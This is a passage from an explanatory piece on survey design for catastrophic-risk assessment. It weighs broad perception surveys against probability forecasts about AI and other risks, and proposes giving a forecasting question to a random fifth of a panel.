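The model question covers one danger. Asking it about all 33 of the Forum's risks would require 165 probabilities before anyone explained an answer, and risks such as inequality have no obvious event to forecast. A perception survey can cover the whole list in one sitting. LEAP can compare AI with all other causes of catastrophe combined. Assuming rapid AI progress, its median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk this century to AI. But that comparison is not enough for a government to decide whether to spend its next million on AI, water shortages or armed conflict.

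Broad surveys also reach people that AI panels tend to miss. About 79% of the Delphi study's experts came from Europe or North America, compared with 56% of the Forum's panel, and the UN heard from stakeholders in 155 countries. A farmers' organisation or a health ministry may notice harms that AI researchers don't, even if its members couldn't sensibly estimate the probability of extinction.

Concern and estimated severity can differ even among AI experts. When Saeri and colleagues asked their whole panel to choose the three AI risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use came 8th of 24. It came 20th for severity, although that ranking used only the answers of people who knew the subject. Asking about concern shows an organiser what people care about, but finding out how likely they think a disaster is requires the severity question. The Forum could ask both by giving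 the model question to a random fifth of its panel. With 1,300 respondents, that would produce about 260 forecasts a year without making the survey longer for anyone else.
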